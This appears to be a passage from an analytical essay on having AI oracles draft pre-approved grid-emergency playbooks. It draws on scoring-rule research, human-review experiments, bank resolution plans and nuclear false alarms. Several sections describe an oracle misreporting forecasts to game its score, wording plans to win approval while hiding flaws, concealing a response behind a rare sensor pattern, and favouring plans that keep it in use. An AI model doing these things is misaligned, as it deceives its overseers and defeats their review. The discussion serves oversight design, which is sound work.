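Karnofsky's case is strongest for a program whose steps an engineer has written out, and weaker for a system that learns to plan from feedback. If trainers reward the drafts that reviewers approve, training strengthens whatever wins approval, which may include wording that hides a flaw. This can happen even though no line of the program refers to approval.

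### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a reward that removes any gain from manipulating readers. Their counterfactual oracle gives its answer and usually shuts down at once with a reward of zero, before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and then rewards the oracle for accuracy. Because the oracle gets a reward of zero whenever its answer could influence anyone, its best policy is to answer as if nobody will read it.

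Write *F* for the quantity in question and *o* for the oracle's answer, and let *I* equal 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². Under this reward, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer.

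To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. A public forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because it changed the profit to 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but not when the public did. If the trainers had rewarded public accuracy, the best forecast for that company would have been 10.5, which would have raised its profit from 6 to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

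*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, forecasts that fail because someone acted on them. If a counterfactual oracle predicts thirty intrusions into the grid next month, the operator can strengthen the network and perhaps suffer only three. The paper also presents a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people don't lose any real answers.

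But the counterfactual oracle is poorly suited to drafting playbooks. If nobody reads an entry, nobody approves it and the executor has no new order. An attack then unfolds as it would have without the entry, so a brilliant entry earns the same reward as a blank one. Armstrong and O'Rourke described the same limit in medicine, where asking the oracle whether a treatment will work yields useful information only if someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased. For the grid, that would mean letting a machine carry out an unread plan on a live network, which defeats the purpose of approval. Testing the plan in a simulator would be safer, but it would also reward plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

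Erasures would also leave gaps in the playbook. If 1% of answers are erased, a playbook of twelve entries has an 11% chance of missing at least one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against filling such a gap by putting the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle anticipates this, it may predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, instead of a world without advice.

The operator could still use a counterfactual oracle for part of the work, such as forecasting how many substations an intruder would reach within an hour. Engineers would then draft the response themselves and might miss a clever split that an oracle would have found.

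Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. Engineers might draft 32 responses to the substation trigger and let the oracle pick one, which conveys 5 bits. People do read this oracle's answers, so its reward must depend only on the current answer. If the reward covered a series of answers, the oracle could gain by giving some that are harmless alone but dangerous together. A playbook with twelve entries and 32 choices for each carries 60 bits, and engineers could vet all 384 responses without checking how they combine.

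### The response not chosen

Even when the oracle picks from a vetted list, it is hard to tell afterwards whether it picked well. The forecast "If twenty substations report an intrusion and we split the network, we have a 60% chance of containing the attack" can be scored only if the trigger occurs. If each of twelve triggers occurs once every twenty years on average, the operator gets about three tests in five years. Each test shows only the result of the response the operator chose, so nobody learns what another response would have achieved.

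This gives the oracle a reason to misreport. Suppose it estimates that splitting the network has a 60% chance of containing an attack and blocking remote logins has a 10% chance. The operator always takes the response with the higher reported chance and then scores the forecast for that response. The quadratic scoring rule gives twice the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

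| What the oracle reports | Operator's response | Oracle's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Split 60%, block logins 10% (honest) | Split | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| Split 5%, block logins 10% (false) | Block logins | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |

The false report scores higher because failure after a login block is easier to predict. The attack succeeds nine times out of ten after a block. The claim that splitting the network has only a 5% chance of working is never tested, because nobody splits it.

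Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the forecast fully determines the decision, no scoring rule can make honesty the expert's single best policy in every case. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) extended this work to markets in which several experts revise a shared forecast and earn money for improving it. In the paper's example, the market forecast gives a solar project a two-thirds chance of profit and a wind project a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

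Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reliably reward honesty only if every option has some chance of selection, with rare exceptions when there is a single expert. The scores also need weighting, most simply by dividing the score for each option by its chance of selection. If the operator splits the network 99% of the time and blocks logins 1% of the time, a score that follows a login block is multiplied by 100.

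The expected total is then the same as if the operator could try both responses and score both forecasts. An honest oracle expects 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34, while one that reports 5% for the split expects −0.085 + 0.82 = 0.735. Chen and colleagues compared the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students have reason to prepare evenly if any question might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

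### Random choice in an emergency

A grid entry that followed this rule would tell the executor to split the network when the trigger is met, but to only block remote logins in a random 1% of cases. This lowers the overall chance of containing the attack only slightly, from 60% to 59.5%, and the operator can set the chance of choosing the preferred response as close to 100% as it likes. But when the login block is selected, the executor takes a response that everyone involved expects to fail. The head of network operations would have to defend that to customers without power, and whoever approved the entry would have agreed to it in writing.

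The operator could leave intolerable responses off the list. But then training wouldn't reward the oracle for accurate forecasts about those responses, and the operator might have ruled out a good one because of a bad forecast.

Random choice would also produce very little evidence, because with the same twelve triggers, the executor would randomly choose the login block about once in 167 years. An oracle that calculates its expected score might respond to the possibility of a random choice, but a system that learns by trial and error needs such choices to actually happen.

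Trials are easy to run in a simulation. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses scoring rules of this type to train simulated agents. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees the circumstances, takes one action and learns only the result of that action. A grid operator could similarly randomize responses during drills and always use the preferred response in a real attack. The oracle would then learn what works in drills, which may differ from what works against a real attacker.

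### Paying the oracle for results

A decision-maker who asks a single expert only for a recommendation does not need to choose at random. Chen and colleagues showed that suitable payments can then make it best for the expert to recommend the action the decision-maker prefers, including when that is the action with the highest expected value.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, examines how much more the expert can be made to reveal. If the decision-maker always follows the recommendation, as the paper assumes, a payment rule that never rewards bad advice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. The shares pay more the better the project goes, so the expert gains by recommending the best action. If the decision-maker offers shares at a range of prices, the number the expert buys reveals the expected benefit.

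Such a rule can't also give the expert a positive reason to report the probability of a particular outcome honestly. Rewarding accuracy on that probability would favour actions with predictable results, as in the login example. This is a serious gap for the approver of a playbook. One way of splitting the network might be certain to cut off 2% of customers, while another has a 2% chance of cutting off everyone, so the expected number of customers without power is the same. The operator can make the reward reflect the difference by treating a total blackout as more than fifty times as bad as cutting off 2%. But the approver would still need to get an honest estimate of the blackout risk from another source, such as independent simulations.

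Giving an oracle a share in a plan's benefit also brings back the problem Armstrong described. The plan produces no benefit if reviewers reject it, so the oracle gains from getting it approved. This problem doesn't arise in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, where the decision-maker accepts every recommendation, but a playbook depends on people being able to reject plans. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to persuade reviewers, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the plan works either.

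An expert may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that such an expert has an incentive to misreport and proposes scoring rules that offset it, in effect by compensating the expert for benefits lost by being honest. If training had given an oracle a tendency to favour plans that keep it in use, designers would have to find and measure that tendency before they could offset it.

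A partial solution is to reward the oracle for how well its plans perform in a simulator that assumes approval, and to have engineers write the description that reviewers read. The oracle would then gain nothing from persuasive wording, though its plans could still exploit flaws in the simulator.

### Crisis advice from language models in a 2024 wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on crisis advice from language models, compared 214 national security experts in 48 teams with three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The scenario was a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, teams advised the US President on how to respond to Chinese militia vessels near an American carrier group and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the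 weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total.

Each model simulated a whole team, including its discussion. The researchers ran 80 games for each configuration, with ten teams of six simulated players in each of eight versions of the scenario. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

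Small changes to the instructions altered the advice. The briefing gave three presidential priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Including these priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels, and it made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. Perhaps the models gave most weight to the first priority. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The players also disagreed too little, maintaining what the researchers called a "farcical harmony" in their discussions.

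The scenario was designed to have no best action, so the experiment measured how the models differed from experts, not whether their advice was good. A model and the experts may still have behaved differently on an action where the experiment found no significant difference. The models also chose from a menu during a crisis, which is easier than drafting a conditional plan months ahead.

An operator can check a current system for the same sensitivity to instructions by requesting the same playbook entry many times, rewording the briefing, removing a priority and trying different models. If the drafts switch between splitting the network and blocking logins, the response depends heavily on the wording of the request. An approver who sees only one draft can't know this.

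## What people can check when they approve a plan in advance

Approving a plan in advance leaves time to compare several drafts of it. In the grid example, people consulting the oracle during an attack had 35 minutes to understand its answer and decide. The same people could spend five weeks reviewing a playbook before an attack. They could have a rival oracle or an outside engineering firm draft the same entry, run exercises, and ask hospitals how they would cope with a power cut. They could also reject one entry, approve the other eleven, and get a better version of the rejected entry within a month or so. A duty manager who rejects the oracle's advice during an attack may have no alternative to use.

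The drawback is that reviewers judge a description of a situation that hasn't happened yet. On the night of an attack, the duty manager knows that it is ten degrees below zero, one line is down for repair and snow has closed the roads. The reviewers know only that twenty substations have reported the same intrusion, and they have to approve the split for every night when that happens.

### Meaning, effect and continued consent

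An approver has to check separately whether the text means what it seems to mean, whether the response would work, and whether people would still want that response when the trigger is met, because an entry can pass two of these checks and fail the third.

Suppose the trigger counts reports of "the same intrusion". Reviewers picture one attacker spreading through the network, but the software groups reports by alarm code alone. All substations use the same code for failed logins, so a forced password change could cause enough failed logins to split the network. The text would then have misled the reviewers. Even if the text is clear, the response could fail because the southern island has too little generation and collapses seconds after the split. The split could also work as planned but cut off the heating in a town full of flood evacuees, which the operator wouldn't have wanted that night.

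| Method | Meaning of the text | Effect of the response | Whether people still want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Shows what the software does with sample sensor data | Shows whether the islands stay stable in a model | Helps little |
| Drills | Show whether staff and software interpret the entry alike | Show whether breakers open and crews can reconnect the islands | Show when managers would call the response off |
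| Independent reviewers | Can restate the entry and compare versions | Can check calculations and question assumptions | Can name people and circumstances the drafter overlooked |
| Second AI system | Can search for sensor patterns with surprising results | Can search for ways to defeat the response | Can list occasions for regret, but people must judge them |

All four methods get weaker if the drafter knows far more than the reviewers. Testing the text on sample data works well against accidental mistakes. If the software does something unexpected in one sensor pattern out of a thousand, 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But a drafter could hide a response by attaching it to one pattern in a billion, and the same tests would then have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. Short entries protect better against this because engineers can check every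 condition instead of sampling.

A simulator contains only what its builders know. Suppose the oracle has inferred from maintenance records that one type of transformer fails when its load changes suddenly. If the builders don't know this, the split will work in the simulator but fail on the real network. A drill on real equipment might reveal the fault, but few operators would open all twelve breakers on a live network for practice, and the transformer might fail only in summer heat.

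Independent reviewers have difficulty checking a plan that relies on something they have never learned. If they ask the oracle to explain, they are no longer independent of it, and its explanation may persuade them even if it is wrong. Rejecting whatever they can't verify is safe, but it rules out the plans that only a very capable oracle could have found.

A second AI system may know as much as the drafter, but it may also make the same mistakes. If people miss 20% of flaws and a second system independently misses 20%, only 4% of flaws get past both, but the second system adds nothing if it misses exactly the flaws that people miss. A drafter and reviewer can also miss the same flaws. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of plans for AI agents, used one model to prepare plans, play the user and review the results. It acknowledged that this allowed correlated errors and used fixed, rule-based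 checks as a safeguard. A grid operator could similarly refuse to approve any entry on an AI's judgment alone when a calculation or physical test is possible.

The oracle may know far more than reviewers about power grids, but that gives it less of an advantage in judging whether people will still want the response, which depends on their values and on the facts of the day. The oracle could help by describing ten nights on which the operator would regret the split. Reviewers could then add conditions that suspend the entry, such as extreme cold or a declared evacuation. These conditions only cover situations that somebody thought of, and an attacker could strike during any suspension.

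### Experiments on approving AI-made plans

Researchers have tested how well people spot faults in an AI's plan, mostly on everyday tasks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Its plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and touring Japan were correct, but those for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and arranging a television repair had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans. About half of those who could edit them, and about half of those who couldn't, were able to correct the assistant's actions as it worked.

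He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the groups that couldn't edit plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one. The average was 87% for both, so a participant's trust was almost no indication of a plan's quality. The researchers thought the plans' clear, logical structure had made them look right.

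Letting participants edit the plans did not solve the problem. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. None of the participants who couldn't edit this plan got a correct result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Edits also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, the assistant acting without supervision succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time when participants could change it.

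Of the 717 cases in which the plan was rated as high quality, 235 still ended in a wrong result. The Japan plan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time when it ran unsupervised. Letting participants correct its actions raised this to 23%. The flawed credit card plan worked 78% of the time without any help, so it was not foolish to trust it. He et al. found that involving people during execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning, but a playbook removes people from execution.

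The participants were paid volunteers who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan or correct result, in a study designed to take half an hour. Engineers with five weeks and their jobs at stake should do better, though a capable oracle's mistakes would also be harder to see. A playbook's simple executor would probably also follow the text more reliably than GPT-3.5 did. This reliability matters because people tend to assume that a system follows its plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, several participants checked an agent's plan instead of its code because they assumed the code matched it.

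Prompting reviewers to think harder has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks with plans and drafts made by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Before giving their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked a button.

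The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that considered a failed step accepted it most often, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result for accuracy reversed, and people who looked for assumptions were less likely than the control group to judge the work correctly. The paper recommends the assumptions prompt, but its evidence is too inconsistent to support a rule for playbooks. Participants also saw the finished draft next to the plan, but someone approving a playbook has no finished response to inspect. Those who tried the prompts found the question about a failed step more helpful, so reviewers may misjudge what helps them.

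Warning reviewers about an AI's weaknesses can also make them too distrustful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, describes an exercise meant to show people a model's weaknesses. It made them rely on the model less overall, instead of only when it was wrong. Reviewers who reacted this way to a playbook would reject good entries too, leaving the operator with the slower live chain.

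People who approve many actions also stop paying attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a central weakness of confirming each action, and reviewing a plan before execution is one alternative. Reviewing a playbook of twelve entries twice a year takes 24 decisions a year, so fatigue should be a minor problem, but it would return if one person had to approve thousands of entries. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A grid reviewer needs that option, or the oracle might keep submitting variations of a split that the company would never accept.

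Reviewers could also check a plan in stages. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. For a playbook, reviewers would have to do this during drafting, perhaps settling the trigger first, then the list of breakers, then the stopping rule. The experiment doesn't show that checking in stages would help them catch a larger number of dangerous mistakes.

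### Anticipatory oversight

Philosophers have asked what a person who sets the terms in advance is responsible for afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve each one. In its example, a secretary agent handles a research leader's email. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, a pattern nobody would notice by looking at one decision.

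In this proposal, the person in charge writes an agenda before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand back control. Afterwards, the person compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. This process can fail in four ways, shown here with invented grid examples.

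| Failure | What goes wrong | Grid example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The approver forgets to exempt hospitals | The person who set the agenda |
| Translation | The system can't take up the agenda in usable form | "5% of customers" becomes 5% of meters, though a tower block has only one | The provider of the system |
| Compliance | The running system departs from the agenda | The software opens a thirteenth breaker | The provider |
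| Inspection | Nobody compares the results with the agenda | Nobody reads the log after a false alarm | The person in charge, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame. If the split cuts off a clinic, the clinic's patients can demand an explanation from the head of network operations. Blame is appropriate only if that person can neither justify the split nor show that, although the entry was wrong, nobody could reasonably have known.

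The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and that nobody has an opportunity to avoid an unforeseeable harm. Baum and colleagues reply, drawing on Kiener's earlier work, that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. This reply fits a playbook well, since the approver signs it in calm conditions with time to investigate. It fits less well if the oracle knows so much more than the approver that the review could not have found the problem. The approver could still have refused to sign, and Baum and colleagues hold that people should delay deploying a system they cannot properly oversee.

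Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that written agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. A company can hold review meetings and file the minutes without changing anything the system does. They concede that their framework can only make this easier to detect. A grid operator could test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting flawed entries among the real ones. If they catch ten out of ten, the operator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 74% of flaws like those. But because people devised the planted flaws, the operator would learn little about flaws that only the oracle could devise.

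Playbooks differ from the agendas Baum and colleagues describe in three ways. First, Baum and colleagues want a system that responds to reasons, which can give way to other reasons in unusual cases, and they reject closed lists of rules even if the rules give correct results. A playbook is close to such a list. The operator could write the reasons next to each entry to help later reviewers, but the executor would ignore them. Second, the secretary agent handles dozens of items an hour, so within a week its owner has many decisions to learn from. A playbook entry whose trigger occurs once in twenty years gives its owner almost nothing to inspect except drills. Third, the account of responsibility covers a single person in charge, and Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it can apply to an institution such as a grid company.

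### Advance directives in medicine and war

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, makes a similar proposal for military systems, modeled on the advance care directive in medicine. Patients use a care directive to record the treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. In an advance control directive, a commander would authorize what an autonomous weapon or vehicle may do while people cannot intervene. The directive would specify the missions allowed, the conditions in which the system can operate, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function. It would also require records for later review.

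The commander would rehearse in simulation at a speed people can follow. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, and speed up that of an undersea patrol on which little happens for weeks. Lawyers, engineers and operational experts would take part, and would have to decide when the system should act and when it should do nothing. Devitt's example is an autonomous vessel that could help a stranded boat it passes, but would reveal its position by doing so.

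Devitt also borrows the requirement of informed consent from medicine. A patient's directive carries more legal weight after sustained discussion with doctors than after a single conversation, and misleading or insufficient information can undermine its validity. Likewise, a commander who received only selected facts could not be morally responsible for the result. This standard would be hard to meet if an oracle both drafted the plan and chose what to tell the approver. The consent could be defective even if everything the oracle said was true, so the approver needs some source of information that the oracle doesn't control.

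Devitt writes that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she acknowledges a lot of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She responds that machines can be confined to a limited set of functions and won't revise what was agreed.

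That answer deals with whether the system will obey. The problem with medical directives is mostly that circumstances change after people sign them, and an obedient machine makes this worse. A relative or doctor can interpret a medical directive in light of the patient's current condition. The software that splits the grid can take changed circumstances into account only if the operator has listed them as grounds for suspending the entry. Devitt's proposal is also untested. She describes how to prepare a directive but reports no trial of whether doing so improves commanders' decisions.

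### Bank resolution plans

For more than a decade, banking regulators have reviewed emergency plans written by a party that knows more than they do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills, that explain how the bank could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. Each bank writes its own plan because it knows its subsidiaries, contracts and computer systems best. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then review it.

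In 2014, the agencies told eleven large banks that their plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and other regulators would behave in a crisis. In April 2016, they announced their findings on the plans of eight large US banks. They jointly rejected five, from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, as not credible or unlikely to allow an orderly bankruptcy. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan.

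Reviewers can find serious faults in a plan even when the drafter knows more than they do. The two expert agencies that reviewed banks' plans didn't need to understand every contract to ask whether a subsidiary would have enough cash in a crisis, or why a bank expected its customers to stay calm. But they disagreed about two of the eight plans they both read, so whether an entry is approved may depend on who reviews it. A grid operator could require two separate reviews and treat disagreement as a reason not to automate the response.

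The agencies could also demand changes to the banks themselves, such as simpler legal structures, and punish banks that didn't make them. Wells Fargo didn't fix all its plan's faults by the October deadline, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017. An approver who doubts that the southern island can run alone could likewise refuse to approve the split until the operator adds generation there. Such a change is often a better remedy than rewording the entry.

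Living wills do not take effect automatically. In guidance for the next round of plans, the US agencies told banks to prepare playbooks for their directors and triggers for action, but the directors still have to decide to file for bankruptcy. By law, the plan also doesn't bind the bankruptcy court. None of the eight banks has had to use its plan, so nobody knows whether the versions that regulators later accepted would work.

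Switzerland came closer to using a plan prepared in advance. Its financial regulator, FINMA, had one for Credit Suisse that would have wiped out the shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's debt into new shares. In March 2023, customers withdrew money so quickly that the authorities had to find a solution before markets opened on Monday the 20th. On Sunday, they announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse with state support, and they did not use FINMA's plan.

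Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that had helped develop the standards for such plans, reviewed the case later that year and concluded that the plan had been an executable alternative. Both could be right, because the legal and financial steps may have been ready while their effect on other banks was too dangerous that weekend, days after several American banks had failed. The planners could check the steps beforehand, but they couldn't know how nervous markets would be when the plan was needed.

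The Swiss authorities had a weekend, enough time to consult people and compare alternatives. If a machine had been set to start the restructuring once withdrawals passed a certain level, they could not have chosen the takeover instead. Switzerland might not have been worse off, though, because the takeover left it with a single global bank whose balance sheet is roughly twice the size of the national economy.

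## Triggers and false alarms: the case of launch on warning

The Swiss authorities knew that the run on Credit Suisse was real, but the executor of a playbook can't be sure that an emergency is real, because something harmless can set off the trigger. Nuclear forces have faced this problem since the 1960s. Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. As with a playbook, staff prepare the plans long in advance because there is little time to respond. But launching on a false alarm could start the war that the weapons are meant to prevent.

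### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. To fire its own land-based missiles before the warheads arrive, the United States has to complete six steps:

1. Detection: satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motors.
2. Assessment: staff at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, judge whether the signals are genuine, if possible with confirmation from ground radar.
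3. Briefing: senior officers confer and describe the situation and the options to the president.
4. Choice: the president picks one of the prepared strike options, or none.
5. Transmission: the order goes out in code, and launch crews decode and verify it.
6. Launch: the crews fire the missiles.

Two sources give times for most of these steps. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, models the warning system of the day. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues against keeping missiles on high alert.

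| Step | Marsh | Union of Concerned Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | Up to 3 min |
| Assessment | 4 to 8 min, including radar confirmation | No more than 3 or 4 min |
| Briefing | About 1 min per conference, partly overlapping with assessment | No more than 1 min |
| Choice | 13.5 to 20.5 min | At most 12 min, probably much less |
| Transmission and launch | 3 to 6 min | A couple of minutes |

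In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide. These estimates differ widely partly because nobody has ever carried out the whole sequence in earnest. Marsh's longer launch time, for instance, allows for crews' shock and disbelief at receiving a real order.

Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 9 to 12 minutes. In Marsh's model, confirmation by a second type of sensor comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, so a president who waits for this better evidence has between zero and three minutes left to act on it.

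### Prepared options and a fresh order

The US president chooses from plans that the military wrote earlier. The first integrated US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, already included pre-emptive and retaliatory options. According to the National Security Archive (2019), planners added an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. Except under the emergency instructions that Eisenhower gave some commanders, US practice has required a fresh order from the president before any plan takes effect. The Soviet Perimeter system could pass on launch orders under set conditions, which made it closer to a playbook.

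Lewis notes that the president cannot take back a launch order if the alarm proves false, and the missiles carry no mechanism for destroying them in flight.

Requiring a new order at the time of launch does not guarantee that the president can choose freely. A 2015 report by retired officers and other experts, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the launch procedure as "pre-scripted, driven by checklists, and enacted by rote". General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces in the early 1990s, said that planners had built a process that strongly biased the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

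The prepared option may also be poor. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, pointed out that the new launch-under-attack option would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and that its explosions could destroy American missiles arriving in a later strike. He recommended cancelling the option, but the government kept it.

The US government prefers the term "launch under attack", which it says requires confirmation from several independent sensors. Marsh uses "launch on warning" for acting on one type of sensor and "launch under attack" for acting on two. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the official term misleading, since nobody can be certain of a nuclear attack until a weapon explodes.

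### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, whom he served as military assistant, to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked for confirmation before waking him. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the country had to strike back. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary.

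The display had shown a simulated attack. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) repeats this explanation. The National Security Archive says that test software somehow fed into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Raw satellite data, which showed no launches, exposed the error. This took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists and eight according to the National Security Archive. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

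The next year's alarms came from a faulty computer chip. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but he still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and a Pentagon display began to show an attack too.

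The chip was in a device that formatted NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD continuously tested the lines by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. Staff concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

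Part of the response continued after the danger had passed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Standing procedures for that type of conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines a second time. Afterwards, NORAD removed the missile count from its test message. Strategic Air Command also changed a standing order that told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare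 NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites had registered reflected sunlight as rocket flames. By his own later account, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false after about five minutes. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

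The useful evidence was different each time. A rule to believe the satellites would have looked sensible after they exposed the 1979 error, but it would have given the wrong answer in 1983. Petrov's reasoning about the small number of missiles would not have helped in 1979, when the display showed an all-out attack. Both times, people used evidence that a simple trigger could easily have left out.

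Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to war, and argued that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the machines' mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, because the same errors during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led to a more dangerous reaction. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, cites Sagan on why close calls are hard to interpret: they may show that the safeguards work, or only that the country has been lucky so far. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed stray data, because confusion continued even after everyone knew the alarm was false.

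### What the figure of 20,784 includes

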